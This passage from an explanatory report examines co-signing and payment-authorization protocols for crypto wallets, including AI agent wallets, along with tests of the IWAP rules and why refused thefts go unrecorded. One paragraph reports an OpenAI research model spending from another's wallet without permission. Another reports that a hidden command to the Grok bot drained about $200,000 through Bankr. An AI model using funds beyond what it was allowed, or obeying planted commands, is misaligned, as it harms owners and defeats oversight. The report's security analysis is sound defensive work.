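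The researchers tested some of the rules in a small program with invented records. It accepted all 3,000 proper requests and rejected all 1,200 improper ones, which covered 12 kinds of fault, such as a changed recipient or an expired approval. In another test, 64 requests of 20 units each competed for a budget of 100 units, and the program accepted exactly five in each of 20 runs. The researchers then removed seven of the checks in turn. Each time, a request designed to exploit the missing check got through, so none of the seven was redundant.

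The most informative test gave the attacker control of the intent authority, the source of the instructions, so every false request looked genuine. In that situation, only the budget limits the loss. The attacker submitted 100 payments of nine units, each with a fee of up to one unit. With budgets of 100, 250 and 500 units, the attacker took 90, 225 and 450 units before being stopped.

These tests check the logic of the rules under conditions the researchers chose. The program did not decode real transactions, split a key among signers, use secure hardware or involve people. Syed and colleagues say that rejecting all 1,200 requests does not establish a prevention rate, and they do not claim that IWAP would have stopped the Binance theft.

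The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet for an agent wallet because, as with Closure, the owner would have to confirm the payment on a channel the agent cannot alter. The protocol's guarantees also do not cover a customer who knowingly approves an attacker's address, which would include an owner deceived by a false invoice.

### Agent wallets that needed no human signature

Agent wallets without co-signing have lost money too. In May 2026, about $200,000 in tokens left a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, through Bankr, a service that carries out trades from plain-language instructions. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that 80% of the money came back.

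On 19 May, Bankr said an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets and promised to reimburse the losses. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), but nobody had confirmed the total loss. The founder of the security firm SlowMist suspected manipulation of the AI, while one victim thought the attacker had obtained private keys. Requiring a signature from a key on the owner's own device would have made either attack harder, though the owner might still have approved the payment.

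An agent can also spend from someone else's wallet. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that used a funded wallet without permission on 26 June to pay fees for testing an app. The tokens were on a test network and had little real value. Co-signing on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented this, because the other wallet needed the protection.

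The two Bankr losses were much smaller than the four multi-signature thefts, but this does not show that single-key wallets are safer. Large organisations often keep their largest holdings in multi-signature wallets, so these wallets attract the most capable thieves.

### The thefts that nobody records

Cases are published after money has gone missing. If a signer notices a strange address and declines, the only trace may be an abandoned request in a private queue, and her employer has little reason to announce it. Four successful thefts therefore cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for co-signing, because the number of attempts is unknown.

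WazirX and Drift both show how a failed attempt could go unnoticed by outsiders. Liminal says its system rejected two altered transactions before the WazirX theft. If the attacker had given up then, outsiders would probably never have heard of them. At Drift, the change of council member on 27 March cancelled the approvals the attacker had gathered, apparently by accident. The attacker had two usable approvals again by 30 March, but without them there would have been no theft to investigate.

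Industry totals do not show how often quorums fail, because one successful attack can account for much of a year's losses. The National cites an estimate of $3.4 billion for all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 and puts the Bybit theft at $1.5 billion, or 44% of that total. The totals also leave out how many wallets use quorums, how much money those wallets hold, and how many attacks their signers blocked.

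The thieves were also unusual. Mandiant attributed the Radiant theft to a North Korean state group, and the FBI attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea. A small firm's agent wallet is less likely to attract an attacker who can work on it for months. Ordinary fraud might not alter what the firm's signers see on their screens, so their mistakes might be closer to independent. But an attacker who compromised a popular wallet interface could reach many small customers at once.

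Custodians and wallet providers could collect better evidence by counting the fraudulent requests that signers refused, the fraudulent requests they approved, and the genuine payments they refused. They would have to investigate refusals as carefully as losses, because they cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the signer stopped a thief or blocked a genuine payment.
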